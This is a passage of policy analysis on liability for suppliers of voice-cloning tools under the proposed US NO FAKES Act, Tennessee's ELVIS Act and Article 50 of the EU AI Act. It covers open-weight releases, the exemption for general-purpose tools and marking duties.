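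Under the NO FAKES Act, suppliers of a general tool would not be liable for the copies other people make with it. They would be liable if they designed the tool mainly to copy specific people without permission, if they advertised it for that purpose, or if it had little other commercial use. In the version first introduced, an individual who distributed such a tool would owe at least $5,000, and most companies at least $25,000.

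This leaves the most capable cloning models outside the rule, which is a serious gap for anyone whose voice has been copied with one. The argument for excluding them is that they are also used to restore patients' voices and translate films, and developers might not release them if they were liable for every user's misuse. A duty to check for consent would be a compromise, but no rule in the table imposes one on suppliers of general cloning tools.

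Releasing a model's weights openly does not change liability under the American provisions. The ELVIS Act covers anyone who "makes available" an algorithm or software, so giving a tool away is no defence, and the NO FAKES Act would also cover free distribution. Liability under both depends on whom the tool is meant to copy.

The AI Act exempts open-source systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. A developer who offers a complete open-source voice cloner in the EU therefore has to mark its output. It is less clear whether someone who publishes only the weights has the same duty, because the Act treats a model as one component of a system. On that reading, a company that builds an app around the weights would be responsible for marking the output. Someone who runs the weights privately may have no duty to mark or disclose anything, although using the output to cheat people out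 of money is still fraud.
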